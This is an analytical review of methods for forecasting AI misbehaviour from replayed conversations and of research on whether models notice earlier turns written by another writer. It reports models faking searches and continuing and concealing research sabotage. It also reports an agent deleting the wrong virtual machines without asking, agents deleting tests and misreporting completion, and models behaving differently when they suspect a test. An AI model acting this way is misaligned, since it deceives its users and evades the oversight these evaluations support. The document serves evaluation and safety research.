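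After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new predictions. Nobody looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found two mistakes. One was in the code that turned scores on difficult prompts into predicted rates, and fixing it made that method more accurate. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the old rate look like a poor forecast.

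| Predictions | Against the old rate | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better on 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better on 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | Better on 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better on 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | Better on 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better on 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Here p is the probability of an average score at least this favorable if simulation were no better than the alternative. The comparison with the old rate failed at every stage. The comparison with difficult prompts still passes the usual 5% threshold after the corrections, but the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, and the paper says the result should not count as confirmatory.

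The April predictions are a fair test of the improved method, because the team made them without knowing the answers. But only the March predictions show what OpenAI could have known when it decided to release GPT-5.4, and neither comparison was significant for the March predictions. In its summary of the research, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning the later update.

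### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had looked something up. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and it is the only new kind of misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. They later found it by running their automated audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have learned of the problem before release. But finding one fairly common behavior is little evidence of how many others an audit would catch.

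It was also the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The real rate was 21 times the predicted rate, while the old rate would have been off by a factor of about three.

To find out what went wrong, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real traffic as well. This splits the error into two factors:

r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first factor on the right compares simulated and real GPT-5.4 on the same kind of prefixes, so it measures how much the simulated environment distorts the rate. The second changes only the source of the prefixes. The factors can cancel, so if the simulated environment halved a rate and the old prefixes doubled it, the forecast would match the real rate despite both distortions.

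The environment caused the largest errors, although the researchers had expected old prefixes to be the bigger problem. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least eight. GPT-5.4 rarely faked searches in the simulation, even when continuing conversations from its own users.

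The team suspects that the main cause was a difference between the software that ran the model and the software behind ChatGPT, and has since changed its setup. This is plausible, because such a difference could easily affect a behavior that depends on a browser tool, but the paper does not test the explanation separately.

The size of the prefix error may also depend on when the conversations took place. Misbehavior rates varied from week to week while the same model was in use, and for the typical behavior this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the model's instructions after release. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

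### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts in its system cards, but it has checked few of them against outcomes. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) included predicted rates for ChatGPT and warned that the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By the time the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) came out in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what happened. It said it would prioritize such checks in future.

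The July forecasts also used a different comparison. OpenAI simulated both models on the same GPT-5.5 conversations, rather than comparing a simulation of the new model with the old model's real rate. If the simulated environment halves both rates, their ratio is still correct. This helps only if the distortion is similar for both models, which it may not be. In the earlier study, the simulated rate of disallowed sexual content fell from 56.2 to 37.8 per 100,000 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7.

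For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported four changes that seemed larger than noise, including a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 30% in false claims to have completed work. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for testing many behaviors. With about 20 behaviors, as many as two such results could appear by chance.

The simulation itself had improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging, but the previous forecast for this behavior was also close to zero.

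OpenAI also simulates how new models will behave as coding agents for its own staff, using another model to imitate tools that would be unsafe to run. In one forecast with a reported outcome, the simulation predicted that seriously misaligned actions, meaning those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. In one real case, a user asked the agent to delete three virtual machines. It could not find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

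This was an easier test than forecasting from old traffic alone, because some prefixes came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misalignment in 73 responses by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of 53%. With so few cases, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 30% to 70% from sampling error alone. Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol did, however.

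These serious cases made up 0.063% of tasks for Astra and 0.135% for Sol. In April, the figure was 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since changed its severity scale and increased the number of misalignment categories from 6 to 11, so the difference should not be read as a steep rise.

### Does the model think it is being tested?

Real prefixes are also harder to recognize as tests than invented scenarios, which are easy to spot. This matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

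Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's responses from real use, simulation and a range of standard tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each complete transcript as real use or an evaluation. Two other monitors searched the model's reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and one for any discussion of how it might be graded or monitored.

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Standard tests |
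|---|---|---|---|
| Reader classifies the transcript as an evaluation | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests) |
| Reasoning about grading or monitoring | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The reader mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. In real use, its false alarms often came from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

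The first measure shows what a model can work out when asked, which isn't the same as what it suspected while answering. The other two come closer to measuring that suspicion, but they miss it if the model doesn't write it down.

These averages could also hide suspicion in the few conversations where the model has a chance to do serious harm. A reader of the forum version of the paper asked whether the suspicious cases overlap with the ones that matter for safety. The reply didn't settle this, but according to the comments on the post by Williams and colleagues, models often mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. They do this in real use too, which may explain why the simulated rates are slightly lower.

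Simulated traffic matched real traffic less closely for newer coding agents. In the September simulation, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible evaluation in 9.6% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the gap might reflect differences between models as well as flaws in the simulation. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading or monitoring was almost equally common in simulated and real traffic, which suggests the simulation wasn't the main cause of the gap.

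Astra's apparent improvement over Sol could still come partly from Astra suspecting that it was being tested. When OpenAI left out every task where either model had mentioned a possible evaluation, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is useful evidence, but the same system card reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models do, so it may have suspected a test in some of the remaining tasks without mentioning it.

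There is a further way for a model to notice something odd, since another model wrote the earlier turns in most of these conversations.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Without access to ChatGPT's private traffic, outside researchers can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their chats.

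Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 WildChat conversations. Forecasts of how often each model would misbehave, based on these responses, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the models' reasoning from the grader, as an outside researcher would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

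Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. GPT-5.1 faked searches on WildChat prefixes about as often as it had in real use, even though the conversations took place long before the model existed. So replaying old conversations can expose a new model's habit even when the habit doesn't appear in them.

Individual forecasts could still be far off. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, which is too wide a range for many decisions. The errors were much larger for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents' work, such as lying about tools and misreporting whether a task is complete. This is to be expected, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and 3% contained only a greeting. A company would learn little from such conversations about whether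 its coding agent will delete tests.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 found any problem in their responses. For the 11 models that also appear in a published ranking based on Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favor OpenAI's models. The ranking changed little with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias. The two rankings may also agree only because both methods measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

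### What the forecasts leave out

A forecast's accuracy depends on its graders, and comparing the forecast with the rate measured after release doesn't test them, because OpenAI runs the same graders on simulated and real responses. If a grader misses half of all cases of misbehavior in both, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high.

The risk is greatest for new kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI tested the monitor it uses for coding agents on 21 real transcripts it had labeled serious, and the monitor rated them serious 97.6% of the time. To imitate an unknown kind of misbehavior, OpenAI then removed each category's description from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of serious cases at least the next lower rating, but rated fewer than half as serious. At the time, people mainly reviewed cases rated serious or higher.

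The method also evaluates just one response. In real use, the new model's answer affects what the user writes next, and some problems may take several exchanges to develop. GPT-5.4 encouraged users to depend on it emotionally three times as often as forecast, but the study doesn't show whether the missing exchanges caused this error. In early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

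A more basic problem is that old conversations contain few requests that only the new model could handle, because people don't ask a model for things they know it can't do. If the company's old agent could edit code but not release it to customers, sampling more old prefixes won't show how the new agent behaves when it has permission to release code. All the models in the main study came from one series, so the results don't show how well the method would work after a large jump in ability.

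Finally, a sample can miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, the probability that it appears at least once in a sample of a million is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

A simulation of that size would therefore miss the failure about nine times in ten, while a service with a billion conversations would have about 100 of them. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

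The search for new kinds of misbehavior has a higher detection limit. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment more often than about once in 35,000 responses, and they found none. They chose that threshold so that any such behavior would very probably appear at least ten times in their sample of 700,000 real conversations. They also assumed that the audit never misses a behavior that appears ten times, but a single rediscovery of calculator hacking can't establish that.

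Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately oversample conversations where failures are more likely, then correct for this in the estimate. Suppose all the failures occur in 1% of conversations and the company can identify that 1%. A million prefixes from this group would contain as many failures as 100 million ordinary ones, or about ten if the overall rate is one in ten million. Dividing the measured rate by 100 would then give the overall rate. This requires knowing in advance where the failures will occur, and any failure outside the chosen group would go uncounted.

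## Does a model act differently when its earlier turns were written by another?

In most of the conversations OpenAI used for its forecasts, an older model had written the earlier turns, and the new model answered as though it had written them itself. In some safety tests, evaluators also put misconduct into those turns. A prefill is text that someone else places in a model's own turns. If a model can tell that it didn't write a prefill, it may behave differently than it would in a run it had produced, and the evaluator would then misjudge the model.

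### Continuation tests

A continuation test gives a model a transcript in which misconduct has already begun and checks whether the model continues it. In the running example, the company could cut the transcript just after step 12, when the agent has deleted the failing test, and give it to a new model. The new model might restore the test, tell the user about the deletion, or report success.

Evaluators use these tests because serious misconduct is usually too rare for live runs to show what a model does after it has started.

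*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, an April 2026 blog post from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes such a test on four Claude models. The models acted as research agents inside AI companies, in 297 scenarios that differed in the purpose of the research, its method, and whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. In the unprompted version, the tested model did the whole task itself. In the continuation version, a separate model first wrote realistic runs in which the agent began to sabotage the research. AISI cut these runs at various points and had the tested model continue.

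| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

None of the four sabotaged research unprompted. The automated judge flagged a few runs, but human reviewers put these down to the judge's errors.

Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. In 65% of the cases where it continued the sabotage and the history included reasoning about sabotage, its own reasoning discussed sabotage but its visible output presented the work as benign. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

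### Continuing and starting

Let s be the probability that a model starts to sabotage its work, and c the probability that it continues once it has started. Sustained sabotage then occurs in a fraction s · c of runs. A continuation test estimates c from histories that another model wrote, but it does not measure s. If s is zero, a model with a c of 7% is dangerous only when it takes over a run that another model has already corrupted.

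AISI points out that when several models work together in practice, one could inherit another's run, and the model that inherits it should notice and correct the earlier misconduct. AISI also says that models that continue sabotage may be more likely to start it in situations the unprompted test didn't cover, but it calls this relationship unclear. It treats the unprompted test as more direct evidence of whether a model will start sabotage.

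If we treat the 297 scenarios as a random sample with one run each, seeing no sabotage is still compatible with an s of up to about 1%. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

The continuation rates are harder to interpret. When Opus 4.7 stops, it may be unwilling to sabotage research, or it may have recognized that it didn't write the history. Suppose a model recognizes a share d of the histories as foreign and never continues those, but continues the rest at a rate c. The evaluator then observes a rate of (1 − d) · c. If the observed rate is 7%, c is about 11% when d is 35%, and about 58% when d is 88%. Both values of d come from experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, described below, so neither result is an estimate for Mythos Preview. But an evaluator who doesn't know d can't rule out that the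 observed rate is far below c.

### Measuring prefill awareness

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell when another writer produced their earlier turns. They used trivial preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, because a model that refuses to continue a plan to take over the world may simply object to the plan. GPT-5 wrote 1,527 questions, each in seven phrasings. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Eight models had enough stable preferences to test.

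The researchers then inserted text into the model's turn, either for or against its usual choice, and measured resistance and detection. They counted the model as resisting when its final answer departed from the position in the inserted text. To measure detection, they asked the model afterward whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text, and it had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

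These are the results for Opus 4.5 when the text argued against its preference:

| Inserted text | What the model does next | Flagged as foreign | Flagged, but went along | Resisted without flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The start of its reasoning | Finishes the reasoning and answers | 35% | 11% | 25% |
| The first 25 or so words of its answer | Completes the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| A whole earlier answer | Gives a final answer when the user asks for one | 9% | 4% | 28% |

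Wang and colleagues report detection as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inserted text the model flags and the share of its own text it correctly identifies as its own. A model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%. On altered reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 67.6%. It never flagged its own untouched text, so that score means it caught 35% of the insertions. It resisted 48.6% of the insertions.

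In these experiments, the tested model, Opus 4.5, had written the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for a particular option, so it was recognizing words it had produced in another context. The researchers put the text in a block marked as thinking in the model's visible reply, because they could not edit its real reasoning, which is private.

The model can do better than 35%. When it could reason before giving its verdict, its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning rose to 96%. But when the question didn't mention tampering, accuracy fell below its usual level for every kind of insertion.

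### Noticing and resisting are different things

Detection and resistance were almost unrelated across models and conditions, with a correlation of 0.08, and different features of the text influenced them. The odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32 times as high when the inserted text argued against the model's preference as when it argued for it. Having another model reword the text hardly affected resistance, but it raised the three Claude models' odds of flagging the text by a factor of 4.7 to 22.7. Rewording had no such effect on Gemini 3 Flash. Even when the researchers had the text rewritten in pirate dialect, DeepSeek V3 flagged none of it, while Opus 4.5 flagged 93%.

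The two measures are somewhat related within one condition. On altered reasoning, the figures in the table imply that Opus 4.5 resisted about two thirds of the insertions it flagged and under 40% of those it didn't. This doesn't show that noticing an insertion caused the resistance, because the researchers asked about authorship after the model had answered. A model that resists has just contradicted the inserted text, which gives it a clue that the text isn't its own. When Opus 4.5 flagged a fabricated earlier answer and explained why, it cited an internal contradiction in half of the cases.

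The model's explanations may not be reliable either. Opus 4.5 mentioned odd structure, usually the visible thinking block, in 97% of its explanations for flagging altered reasoning. But the untouched responses printed in the paper contain the same kind of block. If the rest do too, the model can't have used the block to tell inserted text from its own.

A model can resist altered reasoning without detecting that someone else wrote it, and this isn't necessarily a problem for a continuation test. A model that drops a bad plan because it disagrees with it is behaving well, whoever wrote the plan. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this with 331 questions about ethics and power-seeking. Opus 4.5's resistance to altered reasoning rose to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell to 53%, close to chance. In the 493 continuations where it resisted, it almost never said that someone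 else had written the text. It treated the position as a leading question or as its own mistake.

### Who wrote this agent's transcript?

The same paper runs a continuation test on 500 synthetic transcripts in which agents do things like copy a model's weights out of a company or sabotage research. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their realism until they passed a threshold. The researchers cut each transcript late in the run, just before a misaligned step, and had the tested model write one continuation.

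Newer models generally did better. GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92%, compared with 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models rarely admitted that the earlier actions were wrong, doing so in under 10% of cases. Opus 4.5 did so most often, in 48%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that newer models might do better because they steer back toward good behavior, or because they are better at recognizing misconduct, prefills or tests.

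When asked who had written the earlier turns, Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of these transcripts. Those answers were all correct, but we can't tell from them how well it recognizes its own work. The researchers would also need transcripts of Opus 4.5's own serious misconduct, which they didn't have because the behavior is so hard to produce naturally. If Opus 4.5 also disowned 88% of its own misconduct transcripts, its balanced accuracy would be 50%, no better than chance.

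This is a realistic possibility. On ordinary software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly everything, including most of its own successful runs. Opus 4.5, however, rarely disowned the objectionable positions inserted in the questions about ethics and power-seeking, so it doesn't reject everything it disapproves of. But those insertions were short and in its own words, while the 500 transcripts were long and came from Gemini. Either Gemini's style or the misconduct could account for the 88%.

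Harmless transcripts allow a fairer comparison, because each model can supply its own. The researchers collected such transcripts from six models in three settings and asked each model whether it had written them. When testing a Claude model, they left out transcripts by other Claude models because they considered the styles nearly identical.

| Transcripts | Opus 4.5, balanced accuracy | GPT-5.2, balanced accuracy |
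|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | 80% | 41% |
| Simulated agent tasks | 50% | 73% |
| Everyday chats | 52% | 74% |

Neither model could recognize its own work across all three settings. The wording of the question also affected the results. On software bugs, Opus 4.5's score fell from 80% to 54% when the question didn't mention insertion.

Some of the apparent recognition came from clues unrelated to authorship. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. In one case, Gemini claimed a successful bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process."

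Another clue came from the testing software, which attached a hidden tag with an encoded message identifier to GPT-5.2's turns when the researchers reloaded saved transcripts. The transcript viewer didn't show the tag, but the tested model received it. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited the tag as its reason for answering "not me", saying it would not put hidden tracking data in its replies. Removing the tags changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points. On software tasks, the rate moved about 9 points in the other direction, which could be chance because each group had only 47 transcripts.

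### When nobody asks

Models rarely mention, unprompted, that one of their earlier turns was written by another source. Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations from public datasets, replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, and gave the same conversations to 14 models. Opus 4.6 was the best at rating how suspicious a turn looked, and would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80% of the time. But when the researchers only told the models to continue the conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's responses mentioned tampering.

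In one extreme example, the researchers took a conversation about a Holocaust denier and replaced an assistant turn with an apology for not knowing about the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked directly, but when asked to continue the conversation, it replied to the user's distress and never mentioned the apology.

This experiment tests whether a model can pick out the turn that doesn't match the others. It doesn't test self-recognition, because the tested models hadn't written the original turns either.

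An insertion can affect a model's behavior even when the model doesn't mention it. In the preference experiments, in about 40% of the continuations where Opus 4.5 resisted the inserted position, it gave its usual answer without acknowledging that position. An evaluator who searched transcripts for remarks about tampering would miss all of these.

The models in this study are several generations old. Within the Claude family, later models were generally better at spotting replaced turns, so current models may be better still. Progress on a related problem, models being misled by prefills, has been uneven. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of alignment but became slightly more susceptible to prefills.

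### How a model reacts to its own text

A model's predictions can change even if it never reports anything unusual. As described earlier, Llama-3.1-70B makes more concentrated predictions when it reads its own answers than when it reads other models' answers. *From Simulation to Enaction* measures this with entropy,

H = −Σ p_v · ln p_v

where p_v is the probability of each possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as it spreads its probability more widely. The same pattern held for all five chat models tested at the larger sizes, each of which had its lowest entropy on its own text. It was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters.

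One experiment in the paper is especially relevant to replay because it kept the inserted words the same and changed only the request before them. The researchers asked Llama to describe haggis and saved the first words of its answer, "Haggis is". They then placed those words after an open request to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. Llama's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher after the open request than after the original one. This held for all eight topics, probably because the model usually settles on a topic before it writes anything, and the inserted words conflict with its choice.

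A model's own words can therefore act like foreign text after the prompt changes. If the company adds the instruction "never delete a test" to the start of an old run, the eleven recorded steps may no longer be what its agent would have written. Higher entropy could also make an unusual action more common among resampled outputs, simply because the model's choices are more spread out. But the experiments used short chat prompts, so they don't show what happens in an agent's run, where the model's text alternates with files and tool results.

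Llama could also report, when asked, whether someone had started its answer for it (a "prefill"). To find out how, the researchers altered the internal record of the user's request that the model uses as it writes. When they replaced the record of an open request with that of a specific one, they could make the model report a prefill in an answer it had written freely, in all eight topics. The same replacement made the model less likely to report a real prefill when the inserted words matched the specific request. In four of the five topics tested, the probability of reporting one fell from at least 56% to below 1%.

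The change that flipped these verdicts lay outside the internal patterns that track entropy and surprise. Llama's answer about authorship and the shift in its predictions therefore seem to depend on different mechanisms, so a model that answers "me" may still be reacting to text it didn't write. This fits the weak relationship between detection and resistance in the preference experiments, although entropy and resistance aren't the same thing.

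Results may also depend on the character the model is playing. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) finds that a model's predictions as its default Assistant carry information about whether it would have written a text, but that this does not hold for other personas. Findings about the default Assistant may therefore not apply to an agent assigned an elaborate role.

### Why old prefixes did little harm in OpenAI's forecasts

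Despite these findings, some forecasts built on another model's turns may still be trustworthy. Williams and colleagues found that using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's own changed the simulated rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most, and that the simulated environment caused larger errors.

The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because the prefixes differ in how much they look like the tested model's own work. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from the same series, and the earlier turns were mostly ordinary answers to ordinary requests, so GPT-5.4 might well have written something similar. In the staged transcripts, a model from another company had done a long series of things the tested model would probably never do. Both the style and the content could reveal the prefill.

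OpenAI's result is also weaker evidence than it might seem that authorship doesn't matter. A 2.5-fold error could turn a true deletion rate of 8% into a forecast of 20%. The comparison changed the users' requests along with the author of the earlier turns, so the two effects could have partly canceled out. The less accurate forecasts from WildChat are similarly ambiguous, because its conversations differ from current ones in users and topics as well as in the models that wrote them.

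The company could test authorship more directly by having the new model reword the old agent's messages while leaving every command and result unchanged. If the deletion rate at step 12 stays the same, the old agent's style probably doesn't affect it. But rewording can leave its own traces. Several models in the 14-model experiment judged paraphrased turns slightly more suspicious than other replaced turns.

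### Controls for foreign turns

The most direct control is to use prefixes that the tested model wrote. *MiRL* (2026), a method for training agents that work in a command line, continues runs from points where the same agent misbehaved, because waiting for the same mistake to appear in fresh runs would take too much computing power. As in the branching experiments described earlier, it has to rebuild the container and discards prefixes it can't reproduce, so the remaining ones are skewed toward tasks with stable environments.

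An evaluator can't replay a model's own transcripts of misconduct it has never committed. Milder misconduct is easier to collect. For example, coding agents cheat often enough on benchmarks with impossible tests that an evaluator could gather a model's own examples there. Even then, the model version and instructions should match the original run, since the haggis experiment suggests that a changed prompt can make a model's own words foreign to it.

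A complete design would compare four kinds of prefix:

| | The tested model wrote the turns | Another model wrote the turns |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary work** | How often does it disown its own normal work? | Does it recognize foreign work without misconduct as a clue? |
| **Misconduct** | Does it disown its own misconduct? | The usual continuation test |

The company can do what the bottom row describes because its agent has already deleted tests. Suppose the agent admits the deletion to the user in 10% of continuations from its own runs, and in 40% when another model deleted the tests. A test that used only transcripts from other models would overstate how often the agent admits its own deletions by a factor of four. The company should use many different prefixes in each group, as it would when estimating any rate by resampling.

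All four groups should pass through the same software, with the same tool format and no leftover metadata. The hidden tags show why the evaluator has to inspect the raw request sent to the model rather than the transcript displayed in a viewer. The groups should also contain similar shares of successful runs, since some models are more likely to claim successful runs as their own.

Evaluators should ask the model whether it wrote the earlier turns only after it has acted, or in a separate branch, because asking sooner could change how it acts. Warning Opus 4.5 about prefills in advance raised its resistance to them by 17 to 45 percentage points, but also made it overcorrect. When its earlier answer had been left untouched, the share of cases counted as resistance rose from 1% to 12%. Because the wording of the question matters so much, evaluators should try several versions and report the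 false alarm rate for each.

Detection and resistance need separate figures, because a change that reduces one may leave much of the other. When Wang and colleagues gave the author of the inserted text five examples of the tested model's normal responses to imitate, Opus 4.5's detection rate fell from 34% to 6% for altered reasoning and from 35% to zero for altered answers, but its resistance fell by less. An evaluator who checked only whether the model flagged the prefills might conclude that they now passed as its own, even though the model still often abandoned the positions in them.
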